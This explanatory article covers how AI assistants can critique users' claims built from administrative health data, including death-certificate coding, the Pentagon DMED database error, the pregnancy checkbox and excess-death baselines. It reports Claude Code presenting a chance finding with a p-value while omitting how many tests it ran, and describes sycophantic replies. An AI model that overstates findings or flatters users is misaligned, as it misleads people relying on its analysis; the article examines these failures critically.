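# How AI assistants should critique statistical claims built by users from administrative health data

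## Administrative health records and the claims people build from them

Administrative health data are records that an organisation keeps to run a service, such as registering deaths, paying hospitals or tracking who has had which vaccine. Clerks and clinicians fill them in for that purpose, not to answer a research question. Epidemiologists use them for research because the records already exist and cover whole populations. Many governments also publish tables drawn from these records, so anyone with a spreadsheet can analyse them. People now bring such tables to AI assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, which can read a file, write analysis code and comment on the results. These users often want to know whether a treatment or policy killed people.

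### Four records of one death

In an invented example, a 78-year-old man gets a flu vaccination at a pharmacy on 3 October, sees a cardiologist on 10 October and dies at home on 20 October.

The pharmacist records the man's identifying number, the product, the batch and the date in a vaccination register. Health services keep these registers to send reminders, trace faulty batches and calculate what share of the population has had a dose. The entry contains nothing about the man's heart, and the pharmacist has no reason to update it when the man dies. A researcher who wants to know what happened to vaccinated people has to link the register to another file.

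To get paid, a cardiologist's office sends the insurer a claim with a code for the diagnosis, a code for each procedure and a price. Claims files are therefore fairly complete for billed care and patchy for the rest. For example, the record of a free dose from a temporary vaccination clinic may never reach the insurer.

A doctor then completes the death certificate, or a coroner or medical examiner does if the death was sudden or unexplained. The certifier records the sequence of conditions that led to the death, here perhaps a heart attack due to coronary artery disease. The family needs the certificate to bury him and settle his estate. Statisticians later assign one underlying cause to each death for the national tables, based on the certifier's judgement, which is often made without a post-mortem.

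Finally, his daughter files an adverse-event report, which records a health problem that followed a treatment, without proof that the treatment caused it. In the United States she would send it to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System, run by two federal health agencies, and in Britain to the Yellow Card scheme. Doctors and manufacturers file reports too. Regulators ask for reports even when people only suspect a link, because they are looking for unusual patterns to investigate.

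Even if all four records are accurate, nobody could tell from them whether the vaccine killed him, because 78-year-old men with heart disease also die in October when they haven't had the vaccine that year.

### From record to verdict

People use administrative health records to make two kinds of claim: that more people died in some period than expected (an excess-death claim), or that more people came to harm after a treatment than expected (an adverse-event claim). Someone making an adverse-event claim can identify the people who fell ill, and the dispute is over how many of them would have fallen ill anyway. Nobody can identify the extra deaths in an excess-death claim. If a county registers 1,150 deaths where a model predicted 1,000, the death certificates won't show which 150 were extra.

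The number that the model predicts, had the event under study not happened, is the expected deaths, or the baseline. Excess deaths are observed deaths minus expected deaths. Because a large country will have more of them than a small one, analysts often divide by the expected number to get the P-score:

P-score = 100 × (observed deaths − expected deaths) / expected deaths

For the county, this gives 100 × 150 / 1,000, or 15%. In an adverse-event claim, the expected number comes from the background rate, which is how often the event happens in a population regardless of whether it received the treatment.

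Either kind of claim runs through five links. The figures here are invented.

| Link | Excess-death claim | Adverse-event claim |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Death registrations in one county, January to March | Reports of a heart attack in the week after a vaccination |
| Count | 1,150 deaths | 60 reports among 1 million vaccinated people |
| Expected number or comparison group | 1,000 deaths, from a model fitted to earlier years | 38 heart attacks, from a background rate of 2 per 1,000 people a year |
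| Estimate | 150 excess deaths, a P-score of 15% | 1.6 times the expected number |
| Causal verdict | "The new vaccine killed 150 people" | "The vaccine causes heart attacks" |

Claims of benefit have the same structure. When a health ministry announces how many lives a vaccination campaign saved, it has also subtracted a count of deaths from an expected number, and its conclusion needs the same five links.

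The last step, to a causal claim, is the largest. A causal effect is the difference between what happened to people who had a treatment and what would have happened to the same people, over the same period, without it. Nobody observes the second outcome, so the analyst has to estimate it from a substitute, such as earlier years or people who went untreated. The conclusion is only as reliable as that estimate.

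When an untreated group is a poor stand-in for a treated one, the usual reason is confounding, a difference between the groups that affects the outcome and whose effect the analyst mistakes for that of the treatment. Suppose an insurer's files cover 1,000 patients on a heart drug and 1,000 who don't take it. Doctors prescribe the drug mainly to patients with severe heart disease, who make up 900 of the first group and 100 of the second. The rest have mild disease. Suppose also that the drug does nothing, and that 20% of severe patients and 2% of mild ones die within the year. Then 182 people die in the group on the drug (180 severe, 2 mild) and 38 in the other (20 severe, 18 mild), so the drug appears to multiply the risk of death almost fivefold. The difference disappears when the analyst compares severe patients with severe patients and mild with mild.

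Every figure in that example is correct and only the conclusion is wrong, which is why it makes sense to check a claim step by step. A user may download the right file, count properly, choose a defensible baseline and find a real excess of deaths, then attribute to a vaccine the deaths that a heatwave caused. The error can also come much earlier, when someone treats a count of reports as a count of injuries. An error at one step leaves everything after it unsupported, but it does not show that the conclusion is false. For example, there may have been excess deaths even if the user chose a bad baseline to measure them.

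AI assistants make such errors themselves. In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, the epidemiologist Kucharski describes giving Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, a file on 100 people with five demographic characteristics and six behavioural measures, all generated from random noise. He asked whether it held any interesting patterns. The agent confidently reported that better-educated people had fewer leisure activities, with a p-value of 0.019, but did not say how many comparisons it had made. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real relationship.) When Kucharski asked whether the analysis was robust given the number of comparisons, the agent counted about 25 tests. It multiplied the p-value by that number, a standard correction, and got 0.475, which is compatible with chance.

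A fresh session on the same file then produced new findings, each with a plausible explanation. The strongest was that women reported twice as many leisure activities as men, with a p-value of 0.0001. That result would have remained significant even after multiplying the p-value by 25. The session may have run many more comparisons, or used a test that didn't suit the data. Either way, one standard correction is not enough to make an automated analysis safe.

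### Two opposite failures

An assistant that receives a user's claim can go wrong in two directions. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they appear to want to hear at the cost of accuracy. For example:

- A user uploads the county's figures and writes that they prove the new vaccine killed 150 people.
- The assistant replies that the analysis is rigorous and the conclusion follows.

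Unwarranted scepticism means rejecting or discounting a result more than the evidence justifies:

- A user uploads the same figures and asks only whether more people died than usual.
- The assistant replies that correlation is not causation and that the vaccine is safe, and never confirms the 150 excess deaths.

In the sceptical reply, the assistant disputes a verdict the user never offered and ignores a sound estimate. The reply is easy to mistake for rigour because each sentence in it might be true. An assistant can wrongly dismiss a claim at first and then, in the same conversation, wrongly give way when the user gets annoyed.

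Changing a conclusion when a user challenges it doesn't prove that an assistant is sycophantic. Claude Code was right to drop its finding as soon as Kucharski questioned it, because the question included a reason (the number of comparisons) that the agent could check by calculation. If Kucharski had only sounded displeased, dropping the finding would have been a mistake.

### What developers ask of their models

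OpenAI and Anthropic both publish long documents on how they want their models to behave. OpenAI revised its document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company explained that models need to use good judgment where their instructions don't explicitly cover a situation. The revision groups the rules under five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain of, and human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand and choose for themselves. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the changes and judged the new text similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

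Anthropic's constitution for Claude dates from January 2026. Mowshowitz says that OpenAI writes rules of action, while Anthropic emphasizes character and virtue.

These are statements of intent. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, quotes OpenAI's admission that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", and Anthropic concedes in *Claude's Constitution* that Claude's behaviour might not always match the ideals in it. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) introduced OpenAI's test of how well its models follow the rules in March, seven months before the latest revision.

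The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) states that, for objective questions, the factual content of an answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question. The model may acknowledge a user's view or ask about the reasons for it, but should not change its position just to agree. When users want a critique of their work, the model should act as "a firm sounding board" and avoid empty praise. The spec also rules out white lies and "lying by omission", which OpenAI defines as deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth. An assistant that notices a flawed baseline and politely keeps quiet about it therefore breaks the rules on both honesty and flattery. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record that in August 2026 the company also clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. This is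 relevant to a user who asks why the vaccine killed 150 people, because the question assumes that the vaccine caused the deaths.

Anthropic's published material supports the same approach in more general terms. *Claude's new constitution* describes holding Claude to high standards of honesty, and its summary of the constitution mentions advice on difficult trade-offs, such as honesty against compassion. In a passage of the constitution quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, Anthropic argues that honesty is "even more crucial" for Claude because its influence on society differs from any human's. Anthropic's sycophancy classifier provides a more practical definition. According to a description that Willison (2026) reproduces, it checks whether Claude is willing to push back, holds its position when challenged, praises ideas in proportion to their merit and speaks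 frankly whatever the person wants to hear. By that measure, 9% of conversations in which people sought personal guidance were sycophantic, though such conversations are quite different from ones about health statistics.

OpenAI's rules on contested subjects address the opposite failure. Its models should never avoid a topic solely because it is sensitive, since the company considers refusing to discuss a polarising topic a form of agenda. OpenAI also forbids steering users, which includes selective emphasis and concealing relevant facts. A model may explain that a theory has no factual support, but it should not issue a blanket condemnation. Under a fairness rule, the model should also apply the same reasoning and standards in similar situations. OpenAI's example is two students who hand in identical proofs and must get identical marks. The company wrote that rule with personal traits in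 mind, but it extends naturally to two claims made by the same method, one that a vaccine killed 150 people and the other that it saved 150.

OpenAI's guidance leaves much of this to judgement. It has one instruction for objective questions and another for subjective ones, and it treats requests to critique a user's work as subjective. A homemade analysis of death records involves both kinds of question, because the count is a matter of fact while the choice of baseline is partly a matter of opinion, even among competent people. The worked examples under the flattery rule concern a definition of the electoral college, a haiku about a hotel room and a preference between presidents, none of which resembles this problem. Mowshowitz makes a related complaint that many of the examples added in 2026 have answers so obvious that they teach little about difficult cases.

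The instruction to give each view attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support" is harder still to apply. The most accepted view usually has the best evidence, but that may not be true when a user brings new figures that contradict an official statement, and the instruction doesn't specify how to weigh acceptance against evidence. A model that relies on acceptance will repeat the official position without examining the user's data, while one that considers only the evidence in front of it may give a single spreadsheet more weight than a decade of studies.

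How much the assistant should hedge is also unsettled. OpenAI prefers a confident right answer to a hedged right one, and a hedged wrong answer to a confident wrong one, but it also asks for extra caution where mistakes could do serious harm. For a claim about deaths, the call for caution supports hedging everything, while the ranking supports saying plainly that the count is correct and the verdict doesn't follow. The assistant can follow both by setting its confidence separately for each of the five links.

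In the passage Mowshowitz quotes from the 2026 revision, OpenAI warns equally against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and one that substitutes its own judgment for the user's. It recommends that the model bring up relevant information and overlooked consequences, then let the person decide. A user may also ask for a one-sided brief arguing that the vaccine was to blame. OpenAI generally permits this, since users can override the default of objectivity by explicit instruction, and Anthropic's category of "performative assertions" covers playing devil's advocate. The October 2025 rules give reasons both for and against adding, unasked, that the brief rests on a bad baseline, because the user has asked for advocacy but probably has not asked to be misled.

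## Errors in the records: codes, reporting delays and database changes

An assistant that receives a claim about 1,150 deaths first needs to know how those deaths were recorded. Each record passed through several offices, and a change in any office's practices or software can raise or lower the count even if the death rate stays the same.

### How a death becomes a row

An American death certificate has two parts for causes of death. The certifier uses the first to list the sequence of conditions that led to the death, ending with the one that started it. The second part is for conditions that contributed but were not in that sequence, which might include diabetes for the 78-year-old man with heart disease.

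According to *Frequently Asked Questions*, a guide to maternal death statistics from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the state's vital records office reviews and registers the certificate, then sends a standard set of data to the National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS), the part of the CDC that compiles national figures. NCHS converts the certifier's words into codes from the World Health Organization's International Classification of Diseases (ICD). The man's row gets a code for ischaemic heart disease as the underlying cause and one for type 2 diabetes (E11) as a contributing cause. NCHS releases provisional counts, keeps updating them, and later publishes a final file.

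| Step | What can move the count when health has not changed |
|---|---|
| Certification | A new question on the form, or doctors listing a condition they used to leave out |
| Registration | A backlog, a public holiday or a long coroner's investigation |
| Coding | A new edition of the ICD, or a new rule for choosing the underlying cause |
| Release | A later download of the same table, or small numbers that the publisher hides for privacy |

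Countries also change ICD editions at different times. The eleventh edition came into effect in 2022, but the Congressional Research Service's *Maternal Mortality Trends in the United States* (2026) reports that the United States has suspended work on adopting it because of the country's withdrawal from the World Health Organization. When a user compares American deaths with those of a country that has switched, the new codes may cause a jump in that country's figures alone.

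### "Due to" and "mentioning"

NYU Langone's *Maternal death rates may be overestimated* explains that US files hold one underlying cause and up to 20 contributing causes for each death. An analyst can therefore count only deaths where a condition is the underlying cause, or all deaths where it appears anywhere on the certificate, and the two totals may differ widely.

In an invented county with 1,000 deaths, heart disease is the underlying cause of 300 and appears on 450 certificates. Diabetes is the underlying cause of 80 and appears on 220. Each death has only one underlying cause, so the two conditions together caused 380 deaths. Mentions can't be added this way, because one certificate can mention both conditions. If 120 certificates do, the 670 mentions belong to 550 people. Adding the 80 deaths due to diabetes to the 220 that mention it is a worse error, because the 220 already include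 the 80.

Mentions are useful for conditions that rarely kill on their own, but they also rise when certifiers list more conditions. The most damaging mistake is to switch between the two counts partway through. A user who compares 220 mentions this year with 75 deaths due to diabetes last year will report that diabetes deaths have almost tripled.

### The military database

In January 2022 the attorney Thomas Renz presented figures from three military whistleblowers at a panel held by Republican senator Ron Johnson. Neurological diagnoses in the armed forces had apparently risen from a five-year average of 82,000 to 863,000 in 2021, according to WisPolitics' *U.S. Sen. Johnson asks Secretary Austin if DoD has seen an increase*. The figures came from the Defense Medical Epidemiology Database (DMED), a web tool for querying summaries of service members' diagnoses. Commentators blamed the COVID-19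 vaccines because the military had vaccinated its members in 2021.

The Defense Department gave its explanation in a paper dated 15 February 2022, which Johnson (2023) enclosed with a letter to the defense secretary. The department rebuilds DMED every month from a larger surveillance system. When staff compared the two, they found about 22 million outpatient visits for 2020 in the larger system but only 2 million in DMED. They traced the loss to a programming error made in August 2021, after a server migration. DMED contained only about a tenth of the visits for 2016 to 2020, so a normal number of visits in 2021 looked like a tenfold rise.

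The military epidemiologist Shauna Stahlman told a House hearing that an analyst had used a count function instead of a sum function, U.S. Medicine reported. If a summary table has three rows for a diagnosis, holding 40, 25 and 5 visits, the sum is 70, but the count is 3 because the function counts rows. The software gives no error message. The size of the undercount depends on how many visits each row holds, which may be why the false increases ranged from 302% for tachycardia to 2,181% for hypertension.

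The department's corrected figures had a fault of their own. DMED data arrive about three months late, so the February 2022 table compared eleven months of 2021 with full earlier years. The department acknowledged this in a reply that Johnson (2023) published that July, after another whistleblower had rerun the queries and got different results. The reply also gave figures for new cases, taken from the larger system. For hypertension, the successive answers were:

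| Data | Change, 2021 against the 2016–2020 average |
|---|---|
| Visits, damaged database | +2,181% |
| Visits, repaired database without December 2021 | +1.9% |
| Visits, repaired database with December | about +12% |
| New cases, larger system | about +23% |

Kime (2023) reported in *Pentagon COVID-19 Case Registry Is Riddled with Errors, Watchdog Finds* that the 12% figure came from the whistleblower. An assistant could have predicted it by scaling eleven months up to twelve, which turns a ratio of 1.019 into 1.11. The February paper contained a clue, since it gave the change in neurological visits as +3.0% from the larger system and −5.7% from the repaired DMED. The same scaling turns −5.7% into +2.9%.

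Some increases remained after the database was repaired. Visits for unspecified myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, were up 130.5%, and visits for pulmonary embolism were up 41.2%. The department reran the whistleblower's analyses and got similar results. It stressed that the number of visits measures the workload of clinics, since one patient can make many visits. For example, visits for cancer of the oesophagus rose by 56.6%, while new cases went from an average of eight a year to nine. The department thought infection was a more likely cause than vaccination for most conditions that had increased. Johnson replied that the department had not made clear how it handled people who had been both infected and vaccinated.

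A timeline in *Sen. Johnson Calls on Unissant to Answer Further Questions* (Office of Sen. Ron Johnson, 2022) compares two whistleblower downloads. The August 2021 download contained 1,239 myocarditis diagnoses for 2021, and the January 2022 download contained 263. An error confined to 2016–2020 cannot explain that drop. Unissant, the contractor that managed the database, linked the count-for-sum mistake to monthly data for 2021, but Stahlman linked it to the earlier years.

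The timeline also wrongly describes 263 diagnoses, against an average of 111.8, as a 235% increase. The count is 235% of the average, which is an increase of 135%. An assistant that holds both sides to the same standard would report the gap in the official account as well as the error in the senator's arithmetic.

### The pregnancy checkbox

A maternal death is the death of a woman during pregnancy or within 42 days of its end, from a cause that the pregnancy brought on or made worse. Before 2003, the causes written on American death certificates missed as many as half of these deaths. A checkbox was then added to the standard certificate to record whether a woman had been pregnant at death or in the year before it. States adopted the new form at different times between 2003 and 2017, so the national rate rose as each state began using it.

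*Evaluation of the pregnancy status checkbox on the identification of maternal deaths* (Hoyert, Uddin and Miniño, 2020) measured the checkbox's effect by coding the same death certificates twice, once with the checkbox and once without it. Coding with the checkbox gave 1,527 maternal deaths for 2015 and 2016, and coding without it gave 498. The 2016 rate was 21.8 per 100,000 live births with the checkbox and 8.7 without it, compared with 8.9 in 2002. Among women aged 40 to 54, the checkbox raised the count 14-fold, from 37 deaths to 523.

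Some of the additional deaths were real ones that the old form had missed, and others were recording errors. Maternal deaths are so rare that even a low error rate can greatly inflate the count. Suppose 60,000 women of childbearing age die in a year, 500 of them from maternal causes. If certifiers wrongly tick the pregnancy box for 0.5% of the rest, they add about 300 false maternal deaths. The error distorts the figures more for older women, because more of them die and fewer of them are pregnant. In 2013 certifiers recorded 147 women aged 85 or over as pregnant or recently pregnant, according to *Good news*, an article published by Elsevier. NCHS now ignores the box for women aged 45 and over unless the written causes of death also mention pregnancy.

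Researchers still disagree about how much of the rise in recorded maternal mortality the pregnancy checkbox explains. *The Impact of the Pregnancy Checkbox and Misclassification on Maternal Mortality Trends* (Rossen, Womack and colleagues, 2020) compared rates just before and just after each state switched to the form with the checkbox. It estimated that the checkbox added 9.6 deaths per 100,000 births to the recorded rate and found that, after adjusting for this, the rate did not change significantly between 1999 and 2017. Earlier studies, using different years and groups of states, attributed from 31% to 90% of the increase to the new form.

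Park, Bilinski and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in Maternal, Fetal, and Infant Mortality in the US, 2000-2023*, compared states that had added a pregnancy checkbox to death certificates with states that had not yet done so. They estimated that the checkbox accounted for 66% of the rise in reported maternal mortality from 2000 to 2019, with a 95% confidence interval from 14% to 117%, so it could explain a small part of the rise or all of it.

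A third approach ignores the checkbox and counts a death only if the certifier mentioned pregnancy among the causes. Axios' *Maternal death rates may be sharply overstated* (2024) reported that K. S. Joseph and colleagues did this in 2024 and found a rate of just over 10 per 100,000 in both 1999–2002 and 2018–2021. The official rate more than doubled over the same period. The CDC told NPR that such methods "are known to produce a substantial undercount", but it also admitted that the checkbox had led to overcounts in the past (Michigan Public, 2024).

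Both sides could be right, because one objection is about the level of the rate and the other is about its trend. If the written causes of death miss the same share of maternal deaths every year, Joseph's rate is too low but its flat trend is correct. The trend would be misleading if certifiers now write less about pregnancy because there is a box for it, and the certificates alone cannot show whether that has happened.

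Every state had a checkbox by 2018, so its introduction does not explain the jump during the pandemic. The official rate rose from 17.4 in 2018 to 32.9 in 2021, then fell to 17.9 in 2024. The Congressional Research Service found almost the same peak in the CDC's second surveillance system, which adds medical records and linked birth records to the death certificates. The two systems are not fully independent, since both start from death certificates, but Park and colleagues also found the 2021 peak after removing the vague cause codes that the checkbox inflates. The 2021 increase is therefore real, but a user who blames a policy for the climb from 2003 to 2017 is relying largely on a change in the death certificate form.

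### Deaths that nobody has registered yet

The most recent weeks in a provisional file nearly always look too good. Imagine a region where exactly 1,000 people die every week, and a user who downloads the register today:

| Weeks before the download | Deaths that occurred | Share registered so far | Deaths in the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1,000 | 98% | 980 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 90% | 900 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 70% | 700 |
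| 1 | 1,000 | 40% | 400 |

Reporting delays can make deaths appear to fall by more than half in two months on a chart. If a new treatment arrived four weeks ago, the user may credit it with saving hundreds of lives. Delays can also hide a real rise, and they vary by cause of death. A coroner's inquiry can take months, so recent counts of drug deaths and suicides are often less complete than counts of cancer deaths.

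The simplest remedy is to drop the recent weeks. The user can instead divide each count by the share usually registered by that point, calculated from earlier downloads. For the latest week, this gives 400 / 0.40 = 1,000. If registrars have become faster and the true share is 50%, the correct figure is 800, so the adjustment is least reliable for the latest weeks, where the user needs it most. Part-years need similar care. Park and colleagues had only January to June for 2023 and doubled the counts, which assumes that the second half of the year resembled the first and would be badly wrong for influenza.

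An assistant should ask when the user downloaded the file and whether its dates are dates of death or of registration. Counts by registration date dip in a holiday week and spike the week after, even when deaths are steady.

### Errors in the user's own file

The user's copy of an official table may contain errors that the original doesn't. Duplicate rows are common when someone joins monthly downloads that overlap, or when an insurer issues a corrected bill and leaves the original in place. Deleting every identical row risks removing real deaths, because two 78-year-old men who died in the same county on the same day may have identical rows in an anonymised file. Only a unique record number can distinguish a duplicate from a second death.

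Merging tables can duplicate records. Suppose a user has 1,000 deaths, 600 of them among vaccinated people, and links them to a register that has one row per dose. If the vaccinated people had an average of 2.5 doses, the merged table has 1,500 rows for them and 400 for everyone else. The vaccinated share of deaths rises from 60% to 79%, even though every entry in both original tables is correct. A merge that keeps only matching records is worse because it drops all the unvaccinated people.

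Many systems fill in a missing date with a placeholder such as 1 January 1900, which analysis software reads as a real date. An unvaccinated person then appears to have been vaccinated in 1900, and if they die, their death is counted as a death after vaccination. When a clerk knows only the month of an event, the system may enter the first day of that month, which creates a false cluster of events on that day.

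Code lists go out of date too. American clinics moved from the ninth edition of the ICD to the tenth in October 2015, so a search for a tenth-edition code finds nothing before then. Broad codes also include narrower ones, so the same visit can be counted twice. Johnson's March 2023 letter lists rises in unspecified myocarditis (I51.4) and ill-defined heart disease (I51) as separate findings, but every visit under I51.4 is also a visit under I51. The search leaves out acute myocarditis, which has its own code, I40.

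### Checks an assistant can run or request

Comparing the user's totals with published ones is quick and catches many errors. *Maternal Mortality Rates in the United States, 2024* (Hoyert, 2026) reports 861 maternal deaths for 2020, 1,205 for 2021 and 649 for 2024, and lists the codes used to count them. A user who gets nearly 1,300 for 2020 has probably included codes O96 and O97, which cover deaths more than 42 days after pregnancy.

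The published total should come from a different table, closer to the original records if possible. The whistleblowers' figures could have matched DMED perfectly and still been wrong. An accurate total also doesn't show that the individual rows are accurate. Kime reported that when auditors examined the Pentagon's registry of COVID-19 patients, its total was within 4% of their own, but they found errors in 24 of the 25 records they reviewed.

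Next, the assistant can plot the same code over ten years, by month if the data allow. An average of five earlier years hides changes over time, which often reveal the error. A vaccine that reached people gradually would not make visits for every diagnosis jump on 1 January. The plot should show rates rather than counts, because the number of people in the records also changes.

The assistant should then compare any jump with a list of known system changes, such as new forms, new ICD editions, server migrations and new record software. *Editorial Comment* (2023), in the US military's medical surveillance journal MSMR, warned that the move to a new health record system had left some data incompletely transferred. If regions changed over at different times, the assistant can align their data by the date of the change, as Rossen and colleagues did with the states. A jump that appears in each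 state when that state changes over probably comes from the records. If every region changed over on the same date, a jump at that time is only a reason to investigate, since a real outbreak can begin in the same month as a software update.

As a last check, the assistant runs the same analysis on an unrelated code as a control, choosing a condition that the treatment could not plausibly affect but that the same people record in the same way. In the damaged DMED data, all fifteen conditions in the department's table had risen by at least 302%, including testicular cancer and female infertility. A single exposure is unlikely to cause all of those increases within a year, but a baseline that is too low could easily produce them.

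Rossen and colleagues planned a similar test with girls under 10 and women aged 55 to 59, because the checkbox should not affect their coded causes of death. A shift in those groups when the new certificate was introduced would have suggested some other change in registration. But this kind of control can detect only errors that affect both the control code and the code being studied. Counts of broken legs, for example, would have looked normal while the checkbox was tripling the count of maternal deaths.

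If the assistant writes the analysis code, it should print the number of rows and of distinct people before and after every merge, because errors in AI-written code can also pass unnoticed. For a summary table, it should add up one small group by hand and compare the result with the program's. For the three rows of 40, 25 and 5 visits, the sum of 70 would have shown that the program's 3 was wrong.

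## Excess deaths: choosing the number of deaths to expect

Once an assistant has confirmed that the county registered 1,150 deaths, it still has to check the 1,000 that the model predicted. Any error in that prediction makes the excess (observed − expected) and the P-score (100 × excess / expected) wrong too. If the analyst sets the county's baseline 5% too low, at 950 instead of 1,000, the excess grows by a third, from 150 to 200. According to *Excess deaths* (2024), from Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS), there is no single "true" measure of excess deaths.

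### One year of deaths, five baselines

Suppose a country registers 100, 102, 104, 106 and 108 thousand deaths in the years 2015 to 2019, and 116 thousand in 2022.

The simplest baseline is the average of the five earlier years, which is 104 thousand deaths. That gives an excess of 12 thousand, or 11.5%. But the average corresponds to the middle year, 2017, so the analyst is comparing 2022 with five years earlier. Deaths were already rising by 2 thousand a year, which accounts for 10 thousand of the 12 thousand excess deaths.

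A linear trend extends that rise. Three more years at 2 thousand a year bring the expected number to 114 thousand, and the excess falls to 2 thousand, or 1.8%. But the trend depends on which year the analyst starts it from. One bad flu season can tilt a line fitted to three or four years, and a line fitted to twenty may reflect conditions that ended long ago.

Neither method accounts for why deaths were rising. Often the reason is that the population is ageing. Analysts can adjust for that with age-standardised rates, which show what the death rate would be if the mix of ages stayed fixed. They calculate expected deaths by applying the earlier death rate at each age to the current population. Suppose the country had 1 million people aged 75 or over in 2019, of whom 7% died, and 9.5 million younger people, of whom 0.4% died. That makes 70 + 38 = 108 thousand deaths. If the older group grows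 by 8% by 2022 and nothing else changes, expected deaths in 2022 would be 75.6 + 38 = 113.6 thousand. If death rates were also falling by 1% a year, the figure would be 110.2 thousand.

| Baseline for 2022 | Expected (thousands) | Excess (thousands) | P-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 2015–2019 | 104.0 | 12.0 | 11.5% |
| 2019 alone | 108.0 | 8.0 | 7.4% |
| Falling death rates, 2022 population | 110.2 | 5.8 | 5.2% |
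| 2019 death rates, 2022 population | 113.6 | 2.4 | 2.1% |
| Linear trend | 114.0 | 2.0 | 1.8% |

An assistant can test a baseline by leaving out the last few normal years and predicting them from earlier ones. The average of 2015 to 2017 predicts 102 thousand deaths for 2019, which is off by 6 thousand, while the trend over the same years predicts the number exactly. Real data are noisier, and a method that works in ordinary years may still fail later, but the test quickly identifies baselines that fail even in ordinary years.

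An earlier wave of deaths can lower the number to expect afterwards, because some of the people who die in an epidemic or a heatwave are so frail that they would have died within a year or two anyway. Statisticians call this mortality displacement. Suppose the trend line gives 114 thousand deaths for 2022, but a wave in 2021 killed 3 thousand of the people who would have died that year, leaving 111 thousand. If 116 thousand people died in 2022, the excess is 2 thousand when the user is asking about the whole epidemic, but 5 thousand when the user is asking about something that began after the wave. Comparing deaths only with the trend line can therefore hide a new cause of death, or lead people to credit a later policy for a fall in deaths that the wave caused.

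### Two official baselines for the same deaths

Until February 2024, ONS used a five-year average. It then switched to a regression model, which in outline is:

log(expected deaths) = log(population) + age + sex + region + trend + season

The sex, trend and season terms vary by age, because a cold winter raises mortality more among the old. ONS ran both methods on the same registrations for the whole United Kingdom:

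| Year | Excess, five-year average | Excess, regression model (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 6,006 | −34,408 (−38,973 to −29,843) |
| 2020 | 84,064 | 76,412 (72,453 to 80,371) |
| 2022 | 38,960 | 43,456 (32,124 to 54,789) |
| 2023 | 31,442 | 10,994 (8,719 to 13,269) |

The average produced an excess for 2019, even though the age-standardised death rate fell by 3.9% that year, the largest fall in a decade. It did not account for years of growth in the number of people aged 70 or over. The choice of method makes little difference for 2020, because deaths rose so sharply, but it changes the 2023 figure almost threefold. A user whose claim depends on a P-score of 2% or 3% therefore needs a much better baseline than one describing the spring of 2020.

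The older method's figure is far outside the confidence interval for 2023. Such an interval accounts for uncertainty within one model but not about which model to use, so a narrow interval doesn't justify the choice of baseline.

Like the old method, the new one includes pandemic-era deaths in its baseline. The old baseline for 2022 averaged 2016 to 2019 with 2021. The new model drops the months in which COVID-19 caused at least 15% of deaths, but it uses much of the rest of 2021 and 2022 to predict deaths in 2023. Its estimate of 10,994 excess deaths in 2023 is therefore relative to a trend that includes some of the pandemic's aftermath. A user who suspects lasting harm from something introduced in 2021 could fairly object that this baseline counts some of the resulting deaths as expected. ONS labelled the figures as still in development, and UK Statistics Authority's *EAP216 Excess mortality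 options* (2024) records that by December 2024 ONS was asking a panel about changing the length of the baseline period.

### WHO's estimate for Germany

In 2022 the World Health Organization (WHO) estimated that Germany had 195,000 excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. In *The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic*, Msemburi, Karlinsky and colleagues (2022) explained how their team had got this estimate wrong.

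*Estimating Global and Country-Specific Excess Mortality During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2022) explains at length that many countries send WHO late or incomplete death counts. Because of this, the team scaled up counts it thought were too low. For Germany, it scaled up the counts for 2016 to 2018, which made 2019 look like a sudden dip. It then fitted a spline, a flexible curve, which continued the false dip downwards, so the expected deaths for 2020 and 2021 came out too low. With the unadjusted counts and a straight line, the estimated excess fell to 122,000 (95% interval 101,000 to 143,000). The first estimate's 95% interval was 161,000 to 229,000, so the two intervals don't overlap.

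The team found a similar fault in its figures for Sweden, where the correction raised the excess from 11,300 to 13,400. An expert told the Science Media Center that Jon Wakefield, who led the modelling, promptly admitted and explained the errors. The figure for Germany has since changed again. *Reports of deaths are an exaggeration* found a figure of 101,505 in WHO's dataset that appeared in none of the WHO-endorsed papers it had cited.

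Kuhbandner and Reitzner (2025), in *Regional patterns of excess mortality in Germany during the COVID-19 pandemic*, calculated expected deaths with an insurer's method. They multiplied the number of people alive at each age by the probability of dying at that age, and assumed that mortality would keep falling slowly.

| Source | Excess deaths in Germany, 2020 and 2021 |
|---|---|
| WHO, first estimate | 195,000 |
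| WHO, revised estimate | 122,000 |
| WHO, later dataset | 101,505 |
| Kuhbandner and Reitzner | about 38,000 |

Their method accounts for ageing directly, which matters because the country's population aged 80 or over grew by 20% between 2016 and 2020, according to *Excess mortality due to Covid-19?*. De Nicola and Kauermann (2022), in *An update on excess mortality in the second year*, also allowed for age and got a preliminary excess of about 2.3% for 2021. Kuhbandner and Reitzner, using later data, got 3.4%.

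These differences can reverse a conclusion. German authorities attributed 115,537 deaths to COVID-19 in those two years. That count is almost 80,000 below WHO's first estimate of excess deaths but 14,000 above its latest one. An assistant that reports any one estimate as "the" excess is favoring one conclusion over another, probably without knowing it.

### Excess deaths after 2021

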